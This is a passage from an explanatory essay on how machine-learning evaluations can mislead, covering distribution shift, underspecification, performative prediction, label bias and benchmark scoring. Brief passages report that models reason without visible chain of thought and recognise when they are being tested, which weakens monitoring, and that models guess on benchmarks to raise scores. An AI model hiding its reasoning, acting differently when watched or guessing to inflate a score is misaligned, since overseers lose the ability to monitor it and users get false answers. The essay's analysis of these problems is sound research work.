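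Tools that give a partial view of a model have done better. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. It averages how small changes at that stage affect the output, over many positions in many texts. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the positions into clusters and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Lindsey says that Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools based on methods for translating internal activity into text, but that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

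These tools matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

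An interpretation of a network's internal activity can be wrong, just like an explanation of a loan decision. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should therefore test interpretations as they would test scientific hypotheses. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or change the inputs slightly. It should also predict how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

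They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, is active whenever this happens. If all the doctors in the available texts are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and only the first would suggest a bias about the profession. Both interpretations fit every case so far, but a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them, because the neuron would be active only if it responds to doctors.

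Real interpretations have failed this kind of test. In one case that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers identified a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests, using text formatted as chat. The finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate four families of methods against their three requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into many candidate concepts | maybe | no | maybe |
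| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model predict named concepts first and base its answer on them | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input | no | no | no |
| Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a given fact in the internal activity | maybe | yes | maybe |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Concept bottlenecks come closest to Rudin's advice because the readable part is built into the network from the start. In a study of knee X-rays by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), such a model graded arthritis much more accurately after experts corrected the concepts it had predicted. But experts first have to choose and label the concepts, and a set that works for knees is of little use for another task.

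## When the model is used under conditions unlike the test

A test score estimates how often a model will err on new cases from the same source as the test cases. If a model tested at one hospital is used in another city, or at the same hospital ten years later, the new patients may come from a different source. The test score then doesn't guarantee anything about the model's error on those patients, even if it is based on a million cases. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference distribution shift. Cox had this problem in mind when he warned about predictions for new conditions.

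### A different mix of patients

Some shifts only change how common each kind of case is. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of heart patients under 70 and 30% of older ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its error is 20%. At a hospital where four patients in five are over 70, the error will be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The analyst can work this out before the new hospital has recorded a single death, using only the ages of its patients:

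$$\text{error at the new hospital} = \sum_g q_g \times \text{error}_g$$

Here *q*ᵍ is the share of group *g* among the new patients, and errorᵍ is the model's error for that group in the old test set.

This weighting works only if every group appears in the test set and is as hard to predict in the new place as in the old one. The Faisalabad records would fail the first condition at most clinics, because all 299 patients had advanced heart failure. No weighting can make those records test how well the model predicts for people with mild disease. The second condition fails if, for example, a new drug makes a weak heart less dangerous. The analyst then needs outcomes from patients who take the drug.

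Freiesleben and Zezulka note that for data that arrive over time, such as daily ozone readings, weaker assumptions can replace the assumption of independent draws from one source. One is stationarity, which means that the statistical behaviour of the series stays the same over time, so a series that drifts does not satisfy it.

A shift can also change how often a positive prediction is right without changing the model's error rate. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will die and for 20% of those who will survive. Its error rate is 20% whatever the death rate. About 65% of its alarms would be right in Faisalabad, where 32% of the patients died, but only about 17% would be right at a clinic where 5% die.

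### New photographs for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect while trying hard to keep the source the same. They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They searched the same photo-sharing site for pictures uploaded at around the same time, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. With 10,000 photographs, chance should move a score by at most about one percentage point.

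Every model they tested lost at least ten points. These are some of the results, with one guess allowed per photograph:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet, winner of the 2012 contest | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

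PNASNet, the best model on the original set, made about 63% more mistakes on the new one. With five guesses allowed, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'} = (L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

*S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the sources they came from. *L* is the model's average loss on a test set or its expected error on a source. The first term, *L*ₛ − *L*ᴅ, measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test set by reusing it. The middle term measures the difference between the sources. The last term is chance error in the new test set, which is too small to matter here.

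One model's scores can't show whether its accuracy fell because of reuse or because of a different source, so Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Researchers had developed the newer ones after many more rounds of testing on the old set, so these models should have lost the most if reuse had caused the losses. They lost slightly less, since each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures, the best model lost 2.9 points and the oldest method lost 12.5.

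The comparison can't rule out that reusing the test set helped all models equally. But a method that predates deep networks also lost 11 points on ImageNet, and it is hard to see why reuse would have helped it just as much.

The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A detail in how people filtered photographs therefore changed accuracy by more than ten points. An engineer could still have used the original ranking to choose a good model, but could not have delivered the 83% accuracy it scored on the original test to a customer.

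The rankings also stayed stable across only a very small shift, between two sets of photographs collected in nearly the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the inference from ImageNet to other image-classification problems as a separate one that needs its own evidence.

### Cues that work only in the test data

A shift does more damage if the model relies on something that is present in the test data but missing in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a neural network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the ink showed in the photographs. In use, the network would have to classify lesions that nobody had marked yet.

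A rule based on ink can score higher on a test set than one based on the lesion itself, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 lesions are cancerous, and doctors have marked 90% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A rule based only on ink classifies 900 lesions correctly, while a rule based only on the lesion's shape and colour classifies 800 correctly. If there is no ink, the ink rule classifies every lesion as harmless and misses all 500 cancers, while the other rule still classifies 800 lesions correctly.

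Here accuracy on the test set conflicts with usefulness. A doctor may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history, so the most accurate predictor for these photographs has to use the ink. Collecting more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

One remedy is to collect data from several places. If clinics differ in how they mark lesions, the relation between ink and cancer will vary from clinic to clinic, but the relation between an irregular border and cancer should not. D'Amour and colleagues cite several methods that look for relations holding across all the places. These methods can rule out ink only if the clinics' marking practices differ. If doctors at every clinic mark suspicious lesions, ink will look as reliable as an irregular border.

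### Copies that differ only in their random start

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that a misleading cue isn't the whole problem. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the parameters' starting values and other random steps in training. The copies scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out cases. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check a model's behaviour in conditions that matter in practice.

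One kind of stress test compares a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs with added noise or scans from a different instrument. A third changes one detail of a single case that shouldn't affect the prediction, and checks whether the prediction changes.

The copies behaved differently on these tests in all four areas studied: object recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The data and the test score don't determine which of many equally accurate models the training will produce, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

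A variation on the earlier two-input example shows how random starting weights can matter. The output is again *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1, and *x*₂ has no effect of its own, but the two inputs are now always equal in the available data. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and training changes the two weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum of the weights to 1 but leaves the difference between them at its random starting value.

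| Starting weights | Weights after training | Expected squared error if *x*₂ equals *x*₁ | Expected squared error if *x*₂ is unrelated to *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 3 |

A stress test can distinguish these models with one case, but no held-out set from the same source can, however large. If the analyst raises *x*₂ by 1 and leaves *x*₁ unchanged, the three predictions change by 0, 0.5 and 1.

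This is another case of the Rashomon effect, but here the effect is unwelcome. Rudin values having many good models because an expert can look through them and pick one that makes sense. In an ordinary training run nobody compares the models, and the user gets whichever one the seed produced. Breiman had already shown that starting values matter, using a small network that had 32 different solutions. D'Amour and colleagues added evidence that the differences show up outside the test data, in systems close to those that companies use.

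Their result also qualifies the argument that many good models exist because outcomes are noisy. Recognizing an object in a photograph involves little noise, yet they found many equally accurate networks for it. A large network can have more adjustable numbers than training cases, so many settings of those numbers fit the training data equally well. Having many accurate networks doesn't make it likely that any of them is simple enough to read.

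Underspecification is easier to deal with than the ink marks in one respect. If some of the equally accurate models behave well under new conditions, an analyst can insist on one of those without giving up accuracy on the test set. But deciding which conditions to try takes knowledge of the subject. A radiologist might think of testing a model on scans from another manufacturer's machine, which nothing in the held-out data would suggest. Some language models also show signs of recognizing tests, which weakens the premise that they will behave the same way in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

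### The pneumonia study

New conditions can also arise because somebody acts on the model's predictions. The standard example is the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how it was discovered.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients.

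They did so because of another model, a set of rules learned by a program from the same records. The rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

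These invented counts for 10,000 patients show how a correct pattern like this can lead to bad advice:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 30 of 1,000 died (3%) | 960 of 8,000 died (12%) | 990 of 9,000 died (11%) |

A model given only whether a patient has asthma will use the last column. It will predict a 6.5% risk of death for asthma patients and 11% for the others, and these predictions will be accurate for held-out patients from the same hospital. But if the hospital gave asthma patients ordinary care because of this prediction, about 200 of the next thousand asthma patients would die instead of 65. Under either kind of care, asthma patients die more often than other patients who receive the same care.

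The figure of 200 assumes that the hundred asthma patients who got ordinary care were typical of the rest, and the counts are not enough to confirm this. If doctors had kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, the true number of deaths would be higher. Pearl holds that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable without experimental data.

The researchers knew how to repair the networks' treatment of asthma, for example by removing that input or training the networks without the asthma patients. They gave up the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive care, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk and then recommended against admitting them. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the coefficient and change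 it.

The worry about unnoticed patterns proved reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, with a curve for each input and terms for ten pairs of inputs, to data on 9,847 patients from the project. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

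Readability helped because doctors could compare the model with what they knew, so it helps less where nobody knows what to expect. In the same model, the risk of death jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, but they can't tell whether the jump has a cause like this or is an accident of the data. They also warn that their curves show correlations, and that removing an input and refitting the model would change the remaining curves. A hospital that removed asthma and refitted the model might find that part of asthma's apparent benefit had shifted to wheezing.

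The choice between the original pneumonia model and one repaired so that asthma raises the predicted risk depends on the model's use. The original is correct for an insurer predicting deaths under present care, and a test set can confirm this. A doctor choosing treatments wants to know what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care. Nearly all the asthma patients in the test set received intensive care, so they are poor evidence about that, and a lower score on them doesn't count against the repaired model. But nothing in those records shows that the repair is the right size.

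### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose the hospital in the table follows the model and gives every asthma patient ordinary care, and 20% of them die. A model trained on the new records rates asthma as dangerous, so the hospital sends all asthma patients to intensive care, where 5% die. The next model then rates asthma as protective again. Each model accurately describes the records used to train it, but its predictions become wrong once the hospital acts on them.

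Predictions that influence the outcomes they are about are called performative. In ordinary learning theory, the source of the data stays fixed while the analyst looks for a good model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, credits Juan Perdomo and colleagues with the concept of performative risk, which drops this assumption. If θ stands for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the source that results from using the model, then

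$$\text{performative risk}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[L\big(Y,f_\theta(X)\big)\big]$$

This is the expected error on the cases that exist once the model is in use. A test set collected beforehand comes from a different source.

Repeated retraining sometimes leads to a stable prediction. Suppose patients get more care the higher their predicted risk, and their death rate is 30% minus half the prediction. The first model is trained on records from before anyone used predictions, so it predicts 30%. The extra care then lowers the death rate to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, so the patients get less care and 22.5% of them die. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 20%, where it matches the death rate and retraining no longer changes it.

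| Predicted risk | Actual death rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.150 |

The only accurate prediction in the table leads to the most deaths. Predicting 27.5% gives the lowest expected squared error, even though that is too high, because it makes deaths rarer and rare events add less unavoidable error. Lower error happens to go with fewer deaths in this example. But if doctors instead stopped treating patients with a high predicted risk, and those patients all died, a model could reach an error of zero by predicting certain death.

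Social scientists debated for much of the twentieth century whether anyone can predict events that react to predictions. When the death rate responds smoothly to the prediction, as it does here, at least one prediction must come true. The death rate is at least 0% when the prediction is 0%, and at most 100% when the prediction is 100%, so the two must be equal for some prediction from 0% to 100%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and computationally efficient, regardless of how predictions influence the data, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. An analyst whose only standard is accuracy can therefore meet it fully and still do harm.

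A forecast that nobody sees or acts on has no effect, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* seems too broad in describing performative predictions as occurring whenever a prediction concerns people. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, mention two important cases where predictions do have an effect. Models of stock prices guide traders, and Zillow's house-price estimates affect what houses sell for. They treat the release of a predictive model as an intervention in Pearl's sense. Its effect can be hard to measure. If a company always computes its estimate from the size and location of a house, its records alone can't show whether large houses sell for more because of their size or because of the estimate.

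### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions still require only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, who only needs to know whether it will rain. It contrasts this with a policymaker who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, who needs to know whether dances cause rain.

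They separate the two with a derivative. Let *a* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff:

$$\frac{d\pi(a,Y)}{da}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

The term ∂π/∂*a* is the value of the action for a given outcome. An umbrella is useful only when it rains, so evaluating this term requires a forecast. The factor ∂*Y*/∂*a* is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. It is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the weather. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂*a* is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings. Neither term is zero when a pneumonia patient is sent home, because doing so saves money but may also kill the patient.

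In a pure umbrella problem, Breiman's standard is right. The decision depends only on the forecast, so it doesn't matter whether the coefficients describe any real effect. Kleinberg and colleagues think that such problems are common and that economists neglect them.

Their main example is the replacement of worn hips and knees. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gets little from it. They used the insurance claims of 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010. Of these patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. A regression with more than 3,000 variables, fitted to two thirds of the patients, picked out the 1% of the remaining patients at highest risk, and 43.5% of those died in that period. (The article's text gives 56%, but the 43.5% in its table fits its other figures.)

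Treating this as a pure prediction problem assumes that the operation doesn't affect whether the patient survives the year, which is a causal claim. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore left out deaths in the first month, since the surgery may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found that physical therapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

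They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, worth $158 million. It would also postpone the operation for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a year of joint pain against a wasted operation. Better forecasts would reduce the number of people made to wait for each futile operation avoided, but would not determine how to weigh the two harms.

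The estimate also depends on patients unlike those in the test. The model was trained on patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, while the replacements had not had the operation. If surgeons had turned some of them down because they looked frail, and the insurance claims don't record frailty, more of the replacements would die within the year than the model predicts.

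## When the score measures the wrong thing

A model can predict accurately for the patients it will be used on and still predict the wrong thing. What counts as a correct prediction depends on the label (the recorded quantity the model learns to predict) and the loss, both chosen before the model is fitted. A held-out test assumes both choices, so a good score can't show that either was sensible.

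### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programs that give very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified for its program the patients with risk scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

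Databases don't record how much care a patient needs, so the developers used next year's medical spending as the label, which seems reasonable because sicker people usually cost more. The software, which did not use race as an input, predicted spending well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

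But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Their blood pressure and diabetes were also worse. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to discrimination, lower trust in the health system, and barriers such as transport and work. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have removed the bias, because Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients.

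To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected very little of this gap. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

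The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
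| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at predicting the label it was trained on. A test score can therefore show which model best predicts a chosen label, but not which label to choose. Here, the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group.

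The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the fitting method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The new labels are also imperfect measures of health, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The program should also go to the patients it would help most, who are not necessarily the sickest. Health systems assume that the two groups are the same, and so treat a question about the effects of care as a pure prediction problem, like deciding whether to take an umbrella based on the chance of rain.

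### What the loss rewards

Even when the label is right, the best prediction depends on how the loss weights each kind of error. Suppose a model gives a heart patient a 20% risk of dying. If all errors count equally, the better prediction is survival. If missing a death is nine times as bad as a false alarm, predicting survival has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and predicting death has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the better prediction is death. Under that loss, the model should predict death whenever the risk is above 10%. Two hospitals with different losses could therefore make opposite predictions from the same model and patient data, and each would be correct by its own loss.

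Language models can also answer "I don't know". A typical test of factual knowledge gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let *t* be the confidence below which a user would prefer no answer, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of a guess is then

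$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and does better to decline.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 questions on a 100-question test. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses on all 40 and gets four right.

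| | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 28 | 60 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −44 | 60 |

The guessing model ranks first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it has learned no more than the other model and gives 36 false answers.

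### Guessing by language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this way of scoring causes false answers to persist. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In their account, a model trained on large amounts of text will sometimes produce a false statement if nothing in the text distinguishes it from a true one. An obscure person's birthday is an example, because no pattern links it to anything else. Developers then improve the model further and compare it with others on benchmarks, most of which penalize an admission of uncertainty as heavily as an error. Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to produce a model that guesses.

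They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough. The benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards have to change their scoring.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but benchmark scoring may not be the main cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that benchmarks reward guessing, but also points to the practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers, since people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Changing how benchmarks are scored would leave this incentive in place. The problem is much the same, though, because the ratings are also a score that rewards something other than truth.

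A more pessimistic objection rests on a proof by Xu and colleagues, summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. This doesn't seem to count against penalizing errors. The proof treats any disagreement with the correct answer as a hallucination, so declining to answer would count as one, and the penalty is meant to produce a model that often declines.

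The penalty requires a model to estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. The same article cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they assign a 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. It is less clear how well calibrated they are on open-ended questions.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on a wide range of topics. The company takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November:

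| Model | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than by all its answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 8 of the other 80 has a rate of only 10%, even though it gives more false answers. This matters for reading the table because only one model was more accurate on the test than GPT-6.2 Astra.

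The rate also doesn't separate reckless guesses from reasonable mistakes. A model that answers only when it is at least 75% sure will still sometimes be wrong, and the rate counts each of those errors as a guess. It leaves out lucky guesses, because they are scored as correct.

Even so, rates of guessing range from 4% to 59% among models whose developers all face the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks can't fully determine how much a model guesses. Google produced a model that rarely guesses, Argon, without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google's next model, Carbon, scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, while its rate of guessing rose from 4% to 11%. Two models are too few to tell whether the two changes are related.

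Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. One of its scores for AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which amounts to setting *t* at 0.5. Its general index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model gets half the questions right and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly, one more guess raises its expected score on the index only if it is more than about 53% confident. That threshold may suit someone looking for ideas to check, but it is far too low for a doctor looking up a dose.

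### From a score to a claim about ability

The two models in the made-up test had different scores and equal knowledge. To infer ability from a score, one needs assumptions about how the two are connected, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what these are. They borrow their approach from psychology, where researchers have long asked what an intelligence test measures. In their notation,

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

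*M*(*F*) stands for the measured scores of a set of models *F*, *A* stands for the additional assumptions, and *I* stands for the conclusion. They recommend stating the conclusion precisely, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Their main example is the claim that better ImageNet scores meant general progress in image classification. This claim depends on three inferences. The first, generalization, is the familiar step from the score to the expected error on similar photographs.

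The second, extrapolation, goes from ImageNet to other image benchmarks. It requires that models still perform well on related problems and that their scores on one measure indicate how they would score on others. Here too, rankings carry over better than error rates. In a study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, sixteen models trained on ImageNet kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks.

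The third inference, which they call conceptualization, goes from benchmarks to the task people mean when they talk about classifying images. It requires that the benchmark capture the essentials of the task, that its data represent the categories properly, and that its score reflect success. More data of the same kind can't establish any of this, so someone has to think about what the task is.

ImageNet does only moderately well here. Its creators took care to vary the size, pose and lighting of objects, but they gave each photograph only one label when about a fifth could reasonably have had several. The contest allowed for this by counting a model as right if any of its five guesses matched the label, but this rule has odd results. If a photograph of a dog on a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses that breed and four unrelated things is right, while one that guesses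 two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is wrong. When experts supplied several labels per photograph, the differences between models became smaller.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, much like Hardt, therefore conclude only that ImageNet rankings are good evidence of which methods are better.

Acting on a score also assumes that the rule for turning scores into decisions reflects what people want from the decision, treats relevant groups fairly and avoids harmful side effects. The health program's software would easily have passed the first inference, since its cost predictions held up in new data. It failed at the third because spending doesn't capture need, and then it failed to treat groups fairly.

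Claims about the abilities of language models are harder to support. Nobody can observe an ability such as legal reasoning directly, so Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory of what the ability is and which answers would be evidence of it. A test may leave out part of the ability, or its score may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the model saw the questions in training or, if the test is meant to measure knowledge, how willing the model is to guess. Freiesleben and Zezulka also advise against simply giving models tests designed for people, because it is unclear whether language models work enough like human minds for the results to mean the same thing. They find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to make grand claims about general intelligence, because DARPA had turned to benchmarks to get away from such claims.

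### Choosing a better target

A defender of predictive accuracy can accept all of this and reply that developers should predict health if cost is the wrong label, and penalize errors if a score rewards guessing. Neither change requires them to give up held-out testing or make the model interpretable. The health software supports this reply, since a new label removed most of the measured bias without any new statistical method.

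Programming benchmarks have developed in the same direction. Older ones, such as SWE-bench Verified, check only whether a model's code passes tests, and code can pass and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers would have rejected. Their employer Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code into the project.

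More than twenty maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over forty hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse code that failed them. Such code scores zero, and other code gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are mechanical. For example, if a model writes a test for its repair, the test has to fail on the original, faulty code.

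One task requires a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a version of the benchmark with larger tasks and stricter criteria, including some that check whether a model has fixed every instance of a bug when the instructions mention only one. The stricter target changed the rankings as well as the scores. SWE-2 had come third of eight models on the previous version with 50.0%, less than five points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version it came sixth with 23.9%, more than twenty points behind. Rankings may be more robust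 than scores, but they can also depend on what the benchmark counts as success. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new best score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers many other kinds of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

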